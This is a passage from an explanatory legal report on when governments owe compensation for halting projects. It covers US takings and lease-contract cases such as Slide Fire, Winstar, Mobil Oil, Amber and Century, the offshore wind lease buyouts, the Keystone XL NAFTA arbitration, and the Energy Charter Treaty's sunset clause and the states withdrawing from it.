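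The largest claim comes from Slide Fire, which had controlled the US market for bump stocks. It says the rule forced it to destroy more than 85,000 of them, worth $350 to $1,200 each. At those prices, 85,000 would be worth about $30 million to $102 million. In June 2026 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims allowed the company to pursue claims for a physical taking of the bump stocks and a regulatory taking of its patents and other intellectual property. The court held that the rule had created new obligations, rejecting the government's argument that it only explained existing law.

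Slide Fire can also try to recover what it spent on destroying its bump stocks. This is an illegal exaction claim, which seeks the return of money that the government unlawfully made someone pay. The court reasoned that the company had saved ATF the cost of destroying the devices. It rejected an exaction claim for their market value because Slide Fire had not paid that value to the government. An energy project owner who complies with an unlawful halt might bring a similar claim for some of its shutdown costs, but only if it did work that the government would otherwise have had to pay for.

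These rulings only allow the claims to continue. None awards compensation, and the parties still have to gather evidence on what the patents were worth. Another company, RW Arms, appealed a March 2026 finding that 73,000 of the bump stocks belonged to Slide Fire. The appeals court dismissed the appeal in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026) on 27 August because the lower court had not finished with the case.

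### How much protection owners should have

The first argument for stronger protection is fairness. If the public benefits from a halt, taxpayers should share the cost instead of leaving it to the few companies that happened to own the affected property. The *Darby* majority added an argument about incentives. Under the government's theory, officials could occupy property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because the occupation was unlawful.

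Judge Timothy Dyk, who dissented in *Darby*, answered that owners already have a remedy because they can ask a court to stop an unlawful order. The *Darby* plaintiffs never did so and waited almost a year before suing for money. He also argued that only Congress may commit public funds, and that agencies will avoid legitimate programmes if each legal mistake can require the government to pay a large sum. The Supreme Court had treated almost $50 billion in rental aid as a reasonable indication of the moratorium's economic impact. In his 2025 dissent, he drew on more than a century of Supreme Court decisions for the rule that unauthorised officials cannot make the government liable.

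Much depends on whether an injunction comes in time. Landlords who challenged the eviction moratorium won, but the trial judge suspended her ruling while the government appealed, and the moratorium remained in force for months. An owner in that position has used the remedy Dyk recommends and still lost income. His argument is stronger against owners who could have gone to court promptly but did not.

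Judicial deference to the government is easier to defend when the halt is lawful and the owner knew the risk. Allied-General accepted the chance that regulators would refuse a licence, and its investors would have kept the profits if the licence had been granted. If the government had to insure such projects against refusal, companies would have less reason to consider dangers to the public before building. That argument is weaker when the owner had every permit and followed every condition. Under *Penn Central*, courts can treat the two kinds of owner differently, though both seldom win.

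Congress can also reduce the conflict by exempting existing property from a ban. In 1986 it prohibited civilians from acquiring new machine guns but let them keep those they already lawfully owned. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims notes that Congress did this partly to avoid paying a large amount of compensation. A law that stops new power plants but lets existing ones finish their working lives would work in much the same way, though the halt would take longer.

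## When the state has signed a lease or contract

An owner whose takings claim would fail under *Penn Central* or *Tahoe-Sierra* can still recover money if the state broke an important promise in a contract. A court can then order the state to return what the owner paid, even if the project would never have made a profit.

The state has defences that a private party lacks, because it also makes the law. Whether these defences succeed depends largely on the contract's wording, so owners with nearly identical leases can get opposite results.

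### Who bears the risk of a new law

The leading case is about savings banks. More than 400 American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, failed between 1981 and 1983, and the federal insurance fund could not afford to pay off all their depositors. Regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones, partly by promising them favourable accounting treatment. If a failing thrift owed depositors $100 million and had assets of $80 million, the buyer could record the missing $20 million as "goodwill" and count it towards the capital reserves that the law required. In 1989 Congress banned this. The government seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts that sued, and the third survived by raising private capital.

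In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held the government liable for breach of contract, but for different reasons. The government had relied on the *unmistakability* rule, under which a contract limits the state's power to make law only if its terms are unmistakable. Four justices thought the rule did not apply because the thrifts suing wanted compensation rather than an exemption from the 1989 law, and the regulators had in effect insured them against a change in the rules. The other three found this distinction artificial, since almost any promise about the future makes someone liable for not keeping it. They applied the rule and found the promise clear enough. An owner negotiating a contract today would want to satisfy both groups with a clause that mentions future changes in the law and requires the state to pay for them.

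The government also raised the *sovereign-acts* defence, under which it is not liable as a contractor for the effects of a "public and general" law. The defence dates from a 1925 case in which a man bought silk from the government and received it late because another federal agency had embargoed silk freight. The defence failed in *Winstar*. Three justices thought the 1989 law was not general enough, because much of its effect was to free the government from its own bad bargains. Four held that even a general law would not have excused the breach, because both sides had expected the capital rules to change and had written the contract to cover that. The defence should be stronger when a safety law covers a whole industry and the contract does not deal with later changes in the law.

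### The leases off North Carolina

Mobil and Marathon paid $156 million in 1981 for leases off the North Carolina coast. The leases allowed them to drill only if the Interior Department approved an exploration plan and they then obtained a drilling permit, to which North Carolina could object. The Outer Banks Protection Act took effect on 18 August 1990, two days before the companies submitted their final plan. It barred Interior from approving any plan for at least 13 months while a new panel studied the environmental risks. Interior wrote that the plan met every existing requirement but that the new act prevented approval.

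The leases were subject to the law in force when the parties signed and to future conservation regulations under certain named statutes, chiefly the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs offshore leasing. They also referred to "all other applicable statutes and regulations". In *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000), eight Supreme Court justices read that phrase as covering only existing law, because the leases listed separately which future rules would apply. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the companies would have paid $156 million "to buy next to nothing". The 1990 act was a new statute, so the government breached the leases by applying it.

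The government argued that the delay had cost the companies nothing because they could not have drilled anyway. North Carolina had objected to the project, and the Commerce Secretary had refused to override the objection. This argument would have been a good defence to a claim for lost profits, but the companies were asking for restitution, the return of what they had paid. The Supreme Court compared them to someone who pays for a lottery ticket, never receives it, and is owed a refund even if the ticket would have lost.

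Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the government had broken the leases but thought a full refund excessive. The companies had knowingly accepted the risk that North Carolina would object, and in his view they could recover at most what the delay had cost them. He had a point, since the refund also relieved them of that risk. But the government had sold them an opportunity to seek approval under fixed rules, which it then changed.

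Mobil's share of the refund was $78,257,565, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (2000). The government tried and failed to deduct a fall in the leases' value. The companies did not get back their annual rents, which were only about $250,000.

### The leases off California

In *Amber Resources v. US* (2008), the Federal Circuit applied the same clause to 35 leases off California, for which oil companies had paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it between 1979 and 1984. None of the leases had produced oil in commercial quantities. An offshore lease normally expires after five years without production unless Interior agrees to extend it. In 2001 a federal court held that a 1990 amendment to a coastal protection law required Interior to check each extension against California's coastal plan. Interior had opposed this reading, but it obeyed the court by withdrawing the extensions and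 ordering all work on the leases to stop.

The government argued that it had always been free to refuse an extension, so the companies had lost nothing they were entitled to. The Federal Circuit replied that the companies had bargained for a decision under the old rules, and that the new rules made a favourable one harder to get. The breach dated from the withdrawal in July 2001, because until then both sides had acted as if the amendment did not apply.

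The court awarded the full original payment even to claimants who had bought their leases from earlier holders at a discount, because a buyer takes over all the seller's rights under a contract. However, it did not let the companies recover the $727 million they said they had spent on developing the leases, because exploration that had not led to production had brought the government no measurable benefit to return. The companies could have sought these costs on a different legal theory, which would have allowed the government to try to prove that the leases would have lost money, but they chose not to. They recovered about 60% of their combined spending on lease payments and development.

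One part-owner, Nycal, held 4.25% of two of the leases and gave up its refund to claim lost profits instead (Justia, *NYCAL Offshore Dev. Corp. v. United States*, 2014). After a trial, the Court of Federal Claims held that Nycal had not proved those profits. A refund is therefore the safer choice for a project that has not yet produced anything.

### The lease in the Gulf of Mexico

Century and Champion paid $23.2 million for a lease in the Gulf of Mexico that began in August 2008. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a spill that lasted 87 days. Two months after the explosion, the Interior Department began requiring companies to calculate their worst possible spill by assuming that oil would flow for 120 days instead of 30 and that no blowout preventer was in place. The bond required for this lease, a financial guarantee to cover a spill, rose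 from $35 million to $150 million.

The companies sued for both a taking and a breach of contract. McLernon (2013), in *US Owes Drilling Cos. $684M In Lease Row, Fed. Circ. Told*, put the claim at $684 million. Their lease had almost the same clause as Mobil's, but the Federal Circuit rejected their contract claim in *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* (2014), because Interior had acted under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act and the lease expressly allowed future conservation regulations under that act. The companies argued that the change was made under a different statute, the Oil Pollution Act, which had supplied the original formula. But Interior's notice had cited only the offshore leasing rules. The Supreme Court left the result in place with a one-line order in *Century Exploration New Orleans, LLC v. United States* (2015).

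| Claimant | Paid for the lease | Source of the new rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobil and Marathon | $156 million | new statute | lease payments returned |
| Amber and others | about $1.1 billion | amended statute | lease payments returned, $727 million in development costs refused |
| Nycal | part-owner of two of the Amber leases | amended statute | refund given up, lost profits not proved |
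| Century and Champion | $23.2 million | regulation under the statute named in the lease | nothing |

A government can thus owe a full refund if its legislature passes a new law, but nothing if an agency achieves something similar under an old one. Showing that the agency could have used the old law is not enough. The government tried this in *Mobil Oil* and lost, because Interior had cited the new act and had already declared that the plan complied with the old rules. Officials planning a halt should therefore choose the legal basis before they write to the owner.

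*Century* is a limited precedent for a halt because it concerned a more expensive bond, not a ban. The companies mentioned Interior's two drilling moratoria after the spill but gave no legal theory of how these broke the lease, so the Federal Circuit did not discuss them. The court also noted that the government can be liable for an action "specifically designed to reappropriate the benefits" that the other party expected. A regulation aimed at one leaseholder might make the government liable under that test.

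The oil cases also do not show how far the sovereign-acts defence protects a general safety law. The government did not pursue the defence before the Supreme Court in *Mobil Oil* and did not raise it in *Amber*. The trial court in *Century* accepted it as an alternative ground, but the appeals court did not need to decide the point.

### Wind farms halted, then leases bought back

Offshore wind developers also lease their sites from the Interior Department. On 16 April 2025, Interior ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to stop building Empire Wind, off New York, saying the previous administration had rushed the environmental review. It lifted the order on 19 May. Equinor said the delay cost it about $50 million a week. In August, citing national security, Interior stopped work on Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. The developers reported losses of $2.3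 million a day, or roughly $70 million by the time a federal judge let them resume a month later.

On 22 December 2025 Interior suspended the leases of all five large wind farms then under construction, including these two, saying that turbines could interfere with military radar. Dominion Energy, which was building one of the five off Virginia, estimated its losses at more than $5 million a day. By early February 2026, judges had allowed work on all five to resume. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that some judges suggested the government was not making its security argument in good faith. *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration also dropped its appeal of a ruling against its pause on new wind approvals.

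These developers had good reason to seek an injunction before seeking money. By the time a wind farm is under construction, the owner has usually spent far more on turbines and ships than on the lease, and *Amber* suggests that a refund would not cover that spending. But an injunction does not pay for the lost weeks, and a contract claim for them would be difficult because Interior's regulations already allowed it to suspend a wind lease for national security. Its standard wind lease also makes the holder bear the risk of later statutes and regulations unless they explicitly conflict with an express term, so a new statute like the one in *Mobil Oil* would not automatically breach the lease. The judges' doubts about good faith might help a developer argue that Interior had misused its power to suspend, but that would be a harder case to make than Mobil's.

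In 2026 the administration turned to paying developers to give up their leases. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Trump administration buys out 4 more offshore wind leases for $765M* that it agreed in June to pay Invenergy $765 million for four leases. Interior said Invenergy would put the money into natural gas plants and geothermal projects. Later that month Duke Energy accepted less than the $155 million its subsidiary had paid for a lease in 2022. The utility would redirect nearly $129 million, about 83% of the price, to other projects, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Duke gives up offshore wind lease for 'partial' reimbursement under Interior deal*. In August another developer announced a $1.2 billion settlement covering projects off New York, California and Louisiana, which brought the total to nearly $4 billion, according to McDermott (2026) in *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore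 wind leases*.

The government probably did not need to pay so much. No court had found that it broke these leases, and the lease terms gave it a fair defence. But a developer that has not started building has little reason to give up its lease for nothing when a later administration might let it build. A buyout, unlike a stop-work order, removes that possibility.

The payments have led to lawsuits. New York and seven other states filed two suits over four leases on 22 September 2026 (WorkBoat, *New York-led coalition sues over offshore wind lease cancellations*). The suits challenge $1.4 billion in buyouts (Schuler, 2026, *New York Leads Lawsuits Challenging $1.4 Billion Offshore Wind Buyouts*). California sued separately over Invenergy's lease off Morro Bay, for which Interior had agreed to pay $111 million. The states accuse the government of breaking several laws and the developers of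 colluding with it (DiGangi and Lutz, 2026, *States sue Trump administration, developers over offshore wind lease buyouts*). No court had ruled by 30 October, when Jones reviewed the cases (2026, *Offshore Wind Buyback Faces State Lawsuits*). A developer that takes such a payment risks having a court cancel the deal later.

### What to check in the contract

The regulation clause matters most. An estimator should check whether it fixes the law at the date of signing, allows future rules under named statutes, or makes the owner accept any later law. In the second case, the estimator should also check whether a named statute authorises the planned halt. A permit may have no such clause and instead let the state revoke it at will, as the Keystone XL permit did.

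A suspension clause can make a moratorium lawful under the contract. The key details are the permitted grounds for suspension, its maximum length, and whether it pauses the owner's rent and extends the lease term. Mobil and Marathon had a separate agreement that did both. The government later argued that the companies had waived their right to a refund by accepting these benefits, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

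Unless the contract provides otherwise, a refund covers what the state received. That can be a large sum for an offshore lease bought at auction, but only a small fee for a power plant on private land. An owner that wants its construction costs back should ask for a clause covering them.

Some contracts set a termination price, or a formula for one, as Germany's lignite contract does for part of LEAG's compensation. The owner then doesn't have to prove future profits, which Nycal could not do, and the state can budget for the halt. In a subsidy agreement, the estimator should also check when the payments end, because a halt costs the owner little if the plant would close then anyway, as RWE found with its Amer plant in the Netherlands.

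A waiver can help either the state or the owner. If the state has agreed to pay for changes in the law, the wording should be explicit enough to satisfy the unmistakability rule. An owner can waive its right to a refund by accepting the state's continued performance after a breach. The companies in *Amber* avoided this by writing that they were supplying information to Interior under protest.

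## Whether a treaty tribunal can hear the claim, as in Keystone XL

TC Energy, the Canadian company behind the Keystone XL pipeline, had only a revocable permit and no contract with the United States that it could sue on. But as a foreign investor, it sought about $15 billion through investor-state arbitration. In July 2024 the tribunal dismissed the case by two to one, without considering whether revoking the permit was lawful. The treaty the company relied on had ended less than seven months before the revocation, and the arbitrators disagreed about whether its protections still applied.

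### Twelve years of applications

TC Energy, then called TransCanada, needed a presidential permit for the section of the pipeline that crossed the border from Canada. It applied on 19 September 2008, according to the tribunal's award in *TC Energy Corporation and TransCanada Pipelines Limited v. United States of America* (ICSID, 2024). The State Department refused in January 2012 but left the company free to reapply, which it did in May. President Barack Obama announced a second refusal in November 2015.

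In June 2016 TransCanada brought its first treaty claim, for roughly $15 billion, under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It argued that it had legitimately expected to get the permit. The claim had an obvious weakness, since the company had never held the permit. No tribunal ruled on the claim, because the company reapplied for the permit within a week of President Donald Trump taking office in January 2017.

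On 23 March 2017 TransCanada signed an agreement that permanently gave up the 2016 claims and any future claim arising from earlier events. The State Department issued the permit the same day. TC Energy later told the tribunal that it had understood the United States to be committed to maintaining the permit as well as issuing it. A company making such a trade would do better to get a written promise of payment in case a later government reverses the decision.

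Trump replaced the permit with a new one on 29 March 2019 because of problems that had come up in litigation over the first. The new permit let the president revoke it at any time and at his sole discretion. President Joe Biden did so on 20 January 2021, his first day in office.

This history helps both sides on liability. A company that was denied a permit twice and then built under one revocable at will can hardly say that the revocation was unforeseeable. But the company had given up a large claim on the day it received the permit, which makes the revocation look less fair.

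### What survived the end of NAFTA

Section A of NAFTA's investment chapter contained the promises to investors, such as fair and equitable treatment and compensation for expropriation. Section B let investors enforce those promises through arbitration. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020. It has its own investment rules but allows new investor-state claims only between the United States and Mexico.

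The three governments added a transitional arrangement, Annex 14-C, for older investments. Each consented to arbitration "with respect to a legacy investment" if the investor alleged "breach of an obligation" under Section A. A legacy investment is one that was made while NAFTA was in force and still existed when the USMCA took effect. The consent expired three years after NAFTA ended.

TC Energy filed its second claim on 22 November 2021, well within the three years. At this stage the United States did not dispute that the company owned a legacy investment. It objected that NAFTA no longer bound it by 20 January 2021, so it could not have breached NAFTA. TC Energy replied that the annex had kept NAFTA's investment protections in force for the same three years as the right to arbitrate. If so, the annex worked as a sunset clause, a treaty term that protects existing investments for years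 after the treaty ends. The Energy Charter Treaty has an express sunset clause, but NAFTA had none.

### Why the majority declined the case

The arbitrator each side had appointed accepted that side's reading, so the president, Alexis Mourre, cast the deciding vote. ICSID had selected him after the two sides failed to agree, although the United States had asked it to consider someone else.

Mourre and John Crook, the US appointee, started from the general rule of international law that a state can breach an obligation only while the obligation binds it. When a treaty ends, its promises and its offer to arbitrate normally end together. The governments could have extended either or both. In the majority's view, the annex extended only the offer, because it provides only consent to arbitration. On this reading the annex still had a purpose, because without it an investor whom a government had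 mistreated in 2019 would have lost the right to file on 1 July 2020.

The majority also noted that the same governments had used explicit wording when they wanted to prolong treaty obligations. The USMCA expressly extends NAFTA's chapter on reviewing anti-dumping duties, and the standard US investment treaty provides that its protections "continue to apply" to existing investments for ten years after termination. At the hearing, the tribunal asked TC Energy for any treaty with an implied sunset clause, but every example the company gave had explicit wording. TC Energy's reading would also have meant that two partly different sets of rules on subjects such as intellectual property and financial services applied at the same time for three years. The majority thought it very unlikely that three governments had agreed to this without writing it down.

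TC Energy reasonably asked why the annex would set a three-year limit if it covered only old breaches, since NAFTA already gave investors three years to file after learning of a breach and a loss. The majority answered that an investor might not discover a breach for many years, and the governments wanted a definite end to claims.

The company also argued that, by accepting the offer to arbitrate, it had agreed with the United States to apply NAFTA's rules to their dispute, whether or not NAFTA was still in force. The majority held that an investor cannot accept more than a treaty offers.

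### Why Henri Alvarez dissented

Henri Alvarez, TC Energy's appointee, found only four conditions in the annex. The claim must concern a legacy investment, allege a breach of Section A, follow the Section B procedure, and be submitted within three years of NAFTA's end. TC Energy had met all four. He wrote that the majority had added a fifth condition about the date of the breach, which the drafters could easily have included if they had wanted it.

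The dissenting arbitrator thought the majority's reasoning was circular. Everyone agreed that the annex was an exception to the general rule that obligations end with the treaty, but the majority had decided how far the exception went by isolating the word "obligation" and applying that same rule to it. The annex named both sections of the NAFTA chapter, and a tribunal would need both to decide a claim. He also saw little danger of conflicting rules, because the old ones would apply only within these claims.

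TC Energy's best textual argument came from a footnote. Some US and Mexican investors with government contracts, in sectors such as energy and telecoms, received wider arbitration rights under a different annex, which covers only events after NAFTA ended. The footnote bars these investors from also using Annex 14-C. If Annex 14-C covered only events before NAFTA ended, the two annexes would hardly ever overlap and the bar would have little purpose. The majority suggested that the governments might have been thinking of breaches that began under NAFTA and continued afterwards, or that the footnote was part of a bargain between the United States and Mexico, though it admitted that the bargain was speculation.

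### What the negotiators had meant

The United States handed over 839 documents in January 2024 after a dispute about legal privilege. The most striking was a March 2021 email from Lauren Mandell, who had led the US negotiation of the investment chapter. When a colleague asked which measures the annex covered, Mandell replied that the negotiators had meant "measures in existence before AND after USMCA entry into force", and conceded that the text could have been clearer. His reasons for this reading were much the same as those TC Energy later gave, including the footnote.

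Mandell's email is strong evidence of what he, as the chief US drafter, intended, and it contradicts the position his government took in the case. But a treaty means what all its parties agreed to, and Mandell wrote the email more than two years after the signing and never sent it to Canada or Mexico. Even Alvarez accepted that the email could not prove a common intention. He relied more on records of the negotiations, such as a US-Canadian term sheet of 28 September 2018 that recorded Canada's agreement to three years' "grandfathering" of investor-state arbitration.

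The majority replied that grandfathering arbitration might mean only keeping the procedure available for old breaches. It also relied on a note describing the annex as covering breaches from before the USMCA took effect. Alvarez said the majority speculated that Canada had changed its legal analysis shortly before signing, and he saw no evidence that it had. Canadian officials may therefore have once read the draft as TC Energy did, but redactions in the published award make this hard to judge.

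TC Energy also cited public statements by US officials that NAFTA's rules would continue for three years. The United States answered that those officials had been talking about arbitration and had not addressed which claims would qualify. The majority did not think past statements, even inconsistent ones, could override the treaty's ordinary meaning.

Mexico told the tribunal that the annex did not extend NAFTA's promises. Canada sent a representative to the hearing but made no argument. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute, thought Canada most likely wanted to avoid undermining TC Energy and Alberta, which had a parallel claim. In October 2024 the United States told the tribunal in Alberta's case that all three governments shared its reading of the annex.

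On the text, the majority probably had the better argument, because the United States had always stated sunset clauses plainly when it wanted them. But the footnote and the email weaken that argument enough that another tribunal could reasonably have decided the other way. In 2021, an even chance of TC Energy winning on jurisdiction would have been a defensible estimate.

### What TC Energy lost

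The tribunal separated jurisdiction from the merits in April 2023 and closed the case after deciding only jurisdiction. The award is therefore not authority on whether a president can cancel a pipeline permit without breaching an investment treaty.

TC Energy had also argued that the United States should not benefit from a "bait and switch", in which it persuaded the company to drop its 2016 claim in return for a permit and later revoked that permit. The majority rejected this argument because TC Energy did not allege that the United States had ended NAFTA in bad faith and was not asking for a ruling on the earlier conduct, for which it would have been too late anyway. The revocation came after NAFTA had ended, and that alone prevented the company from bringing a NAFTA claim.

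TC Energy received nothing and had to pay about $1.48 million towards the US government's costs. Including its own lawyers, experts and share of the tribunal's fees, it paid roughly $5 million. The company said the ruling did not fit the plain meaning of the two treaties (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2024). The C.D. Howe Institute (2024), a Canadian think tank, said TC Energy had no further recourse, because it could not appeal and had had to waive its right to claim in domestic courts. It could in principle have sought annulment, but a debatable reading of a treaty is not a ground for that.

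### Alberta and Westmoreland

Alberta had supported Keystone XL through a provincial body, the Alberta Petroleum Marketing Commission. The commission claimed C$1.3 billion, and Herman notes in *Alberta Breaks New Ground in its Keystone Appeal* that it was unusual for a province to bring such a claim. The commission faced the same problem as TC Energy because its claim concerned the same revocation. Another tribunal's award did not bind the arbitrators in the commission's case, so they could have preferred Alvarez's reading.

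Even then the commission would have had to show that it owned an investment in the United States on the day of the revocation. The U.S. Department of State's *The United States of America's Memorial on Its Preliminary Objections* (2024) explains why the US government thought it owned none. The commission had funded a Canadian company, temporarily funded a US company, and guaranteed a loan to TC Energy. The commission accepted that the guarantee was not an investment for this purpose. The US government argued that the money in the Canadian company was an investment in Canada. The commission had sold its stake in the US company only weeks before Biden revoked the permit, once TC Energy had found other finance, and had taken the money back to Canada. A dismissal on either ground would leave the province's taxpayers with the whole loss.

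Westmoreland, an American coal company, bought mines in Alberta in April 2014. In November 2015, the province announced that it would end emissions from coal-fired power by 2030. The measures Westmoreland complained of began years before NAFTA ended, so its problem was not the date of the breach, as TC Energy's was. It objected because Alberta agreed to pay three Canadian power companies C$1.36 billion over 14 years to stop burning coal but gave Westmoreland nothing, although its mines supplied some of the plants (ICSID, *Westmoreland Coal Company v. Government of Canada*, 2024).

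Westmoreland filed a claim in 2018 but withdrew it after going through bankruptcy and selling its coal assets. The company that took over the assets brought its own claim, which another tribunal dismissed. The original Westmoreland filed again on 14 October 2022. The tribunal dismissed this claim on 17 December 2024 because it was filed too late and Westmoreland had no legacy investment, according to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*. As in Keystone XL, the tribunal did not decide whether the government had treated the investor unfairly.

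### Reviving the pipeline

In August 2026 Trump suggested on social media that reviving Keystone XL was part of his tariff negotiations with Canada (Krugel, *A look back at the Keystone XL pipeline drama*, 2026). On 3 December he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is meant to speed up permits for energy and other infrastructure. It also protects permits already issued, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). At the ceremony Trump said that an approval could no longer be revoked and that the pipeline would now be completed (quoted in IANS, *Trump says Keystone XL pipeline will be completed*, 2026).

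The protection in the Senate's version of the bill looks narrow. According to *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent* (Jaramillo, 2026), it barred federal agencies from revoking or altering a private developer's permit, except in cases of fraud, court orders, violations of law or urgent new threats. An agency that could not prove an exception would owe the developer 25 to 50% of its costs. The rule covered permits in effect on or after 16 September 2026, so Keystone XL would need a new permit to benefit. It also applied only to agencies, whereas Biden revoked the 2019 permit himself, and a later Congress can repeal it.

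Repeated reversals reduce what a permit is worth even while it is in force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipeline costs $10 billion to build and its future income is worth $14 billion today. With a secure permit, the project is worth $4 billion. If there is a 30% chance that a new president will revoke the permit after the owner has spent an unrecoverable $5 billion, the project's expected value drops to $1.3 billion. At a risk of about 44%, the expected value is zero, and a sensible company will not start. With a 30% risk, a right to recover half of the lost $5 billion would raise the expected value to about $2 billion.

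A Canadian owner of a revived Keystone XL would be in a weaker legal position than TC Energy was in 2021. The consent to arbitration in Annex 14-C expired in mid-2023, and the USMCA does not otherwise let Canadian investors bring arbitration claims against the United States. If a future president revoked the new permit, the owner would have to rely on US law.

### Five checks on jurisdiction

An estimator can check jurisdiction from the treaty, the company register and a calendar. The three claims compare as follows.

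| Check | TC Energy | Alberta's commission | Westmoreland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Canadian | Canadian provincial body | American |
| Qualifying investment | not disputed | disputed, US stake sold weeks earlier | none, assets sold |
| Date of breach | after NAFTA ended | after NAFTA ended | measures began under NAFTA |
| Consent in force | yes | no separate US objection | yes |
| Time limit for filing | no separate US objection | no separate US objection | missed |

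A parent company may meet a treaty's nationality requirement even if its local subsidiary does not. Westmoreland was incorporated in Delaware, though it held its main Alberta company through companies in Quebec, the Netherlands and Alberta.

The claimant must own an investment in the host state on the dates the treaty specifies. Emergency refinancing and bankruptcy sales often follow a halt or come just before one, and either can destroy a claim. An owner should take legal advice before selling.

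To date the breach, the estimator needs to know the day the state acted and the day its treaty obligations ended. A phase-out may involve an announcement, a law and a closure years apart, and some of these may happen when the treaty is not in force. The Keystone majority thought a NAFTA tribunal could not rule on the part of a continuing breach that came after NAFTA ended.

Consent to arbitrate needs a separate check because, as in TC Energy's case, it can remain in force after the treaty obligations it was meant to enforce have ended. Obligations can also exist without that consent, as under the USMCA, which still requires the United States to treat Canadian investors in certain ways but does not let them bring arbitration claims themselves.

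*Time limits.* NAFTA gave investors three years to bring a claim, starting when they knew, or should have known, of both the breach and the loss. This limit is separate from the expiry of consent. Westmoreland brought its 2022 claim before consent expired but after the three years had run, and its earlier filing in 2018 did not make the later claim timely. An investor considering withdrawing a claim should therefore check first that it would still have time to refile.

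## How far leaving the Energy Charter Treaty ends claims

TC Energy lost because NAFTA's protections for investors had ended with the treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments in much of Europe and Asia, by contrast protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. Many European states have left since 2023, but a halt they order today could still lead to claims. The EU's highest court, however, holds that the treaty never let companies from EU countries take an EU state to arbitration.

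### What the treaty protects

The *Energy Charter Treaty* (1994) covers almost any asset that an investor from one member state owns or controls in another member's energy sector. The host state must treat the investor fairly and equitably, avoid unreasonable or discriminatory measures, and keep its agreements with the investor. If it expropriates the investment, it owes the market value just before the expropriation became known, plus interest. An investor must try to settle a dispute for three months before it can go to arbitration.

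The Energy Charter Treaty's members have included most of Europe, Japan, Türkiye and the Central Asian states. The United States, Canada and China are not members. A company from outside can sometimes claim through a subsidiary in a member state, but the host state may refuse protection if the subsidiary does no substantial business where it is registered. That rule could matter to a claim by Litasco, a Geneva-based company in Russia's Lukoil group. Litasco gave Bulgaria notice of the claim in February 2026, under the Energy Charter Treaty and a Swiss-Bulgarian treaty, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Litasco SA Statement Regarding Submitting Notice of Dispute* (2026).

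### A plant halted ten years after withdrawal

A state leaves by giving written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. The sunset clause then protects existing investments for another 20 years.

Suppose a Japanese company bought a German gas plant in June 2020. Germany's withdrawal took effect on 20 December 2023, so the treaty protects the plant for another 20 years, until December 2043. If Germany orders the plant to close in December 2033, the owner can still bring a claim. It would have no claim under this treaty if it had bought the plant in January 2024, or if Germany waited until 2044 to close it. Money spent on the plant after the withdrawal is harder to classify, since a new turbine could count as part of the old investment or as a new one.

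The clause also protects the departing state's investors abroad. For example, a German company that owned a Swiss power plant when Germany left the treaty in 2023 keeps its protection in Switzerland.

The treaty's 20-year sunset period is unusually long. *Energy Charter Treaty Reform*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, reports that most investment treaties with a sunset clause provide for ten years or less. By 2021 Italy had faced at least seven claims that relied on the Energy Charter Treaty's clause, including one from Rockhopper. The claims totalled more than $400 million.

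### Who has left

Most of the dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty* and notices in the Energy Charter Secretariat's *All News*.

| Member leaving | Withdrawal takes effect | Existing investments protected until |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 January 2016 | January 2036 |
| France | 8 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Germany | 20 December 2023 | December 2043 |
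| Poland | 29 December 2023 | December 2043 |
| Luxembourg | 17 June 2024 | June 2044 |
| Slovenia | 14 October 2024 | October 2044 |
| Portugal | 2 February 2025 | February 2045 |
| Spain | 17 April 2025 | April 2045 |
| United Kingdom | April 2025 | April 2045 |
| Netherlands, EU and Euratom | 28 June 2025 | June 2045 |
| Denmark | 4 September 2025 | September 2045 |
| Lithuania | 8 August 2026 | August 2046 |
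| Iceland | 17 March 2027 | March 2047 |
| Ireland | April 2027 | April 2047 |
| Romania | 23 May 2027 | May 2047 |
| Bulgaria | August 2027 | August 2047 |
| Moldova | September 2027 | September 2047 |
| Sweden | October 2027 | October 2047 |

Twelve EU states have not given notice to leave the treaty: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia. The European Commission wants them to leave and, according to BTA's *EC Calls on Bulgaria to Withdraw from Energy Charter Treaty*, has sent formal notices to every EU country that stayed after the EU itself left. It argues that the EU has exclusive power over trade and investment and that these countries no longer have the EU's permission to take part.

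### The modernised treaty

The remaining members adopted a reformed text on 3 December 2024. The law firm Steptoe (2025) sets out the main changes. The new text lists the kinds of conduct that count as unfair treatment and drops the promise of "stable" conditions, which investors had often relied on when a state changed its rules. Non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation unless they are manifestly excessive. EU investors can no longer bring arbitration claims against EU states.

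The reform also removes protection from most fossil-fuel investments in the EU countries that remain members. Those made since 3 September 2025 are already excluded. Older ones lose their protection in September 2035, or by the end of 2040 at the latest.

Most of the amendments, apart from the exclusion of new fossil-fuel investments, apply only provisionally. About 30 states accepted provisional application, while others, including Japan, Switzerland, Austria and Finland, opted out and still apply the old text. The amendments will fully enter into force only after three-quarters of the members ratify them, and only for the members that have ratified. Slovakia and Croatia ratified in 2026, but the treaty has about 40 members, so the threshold is still far off.

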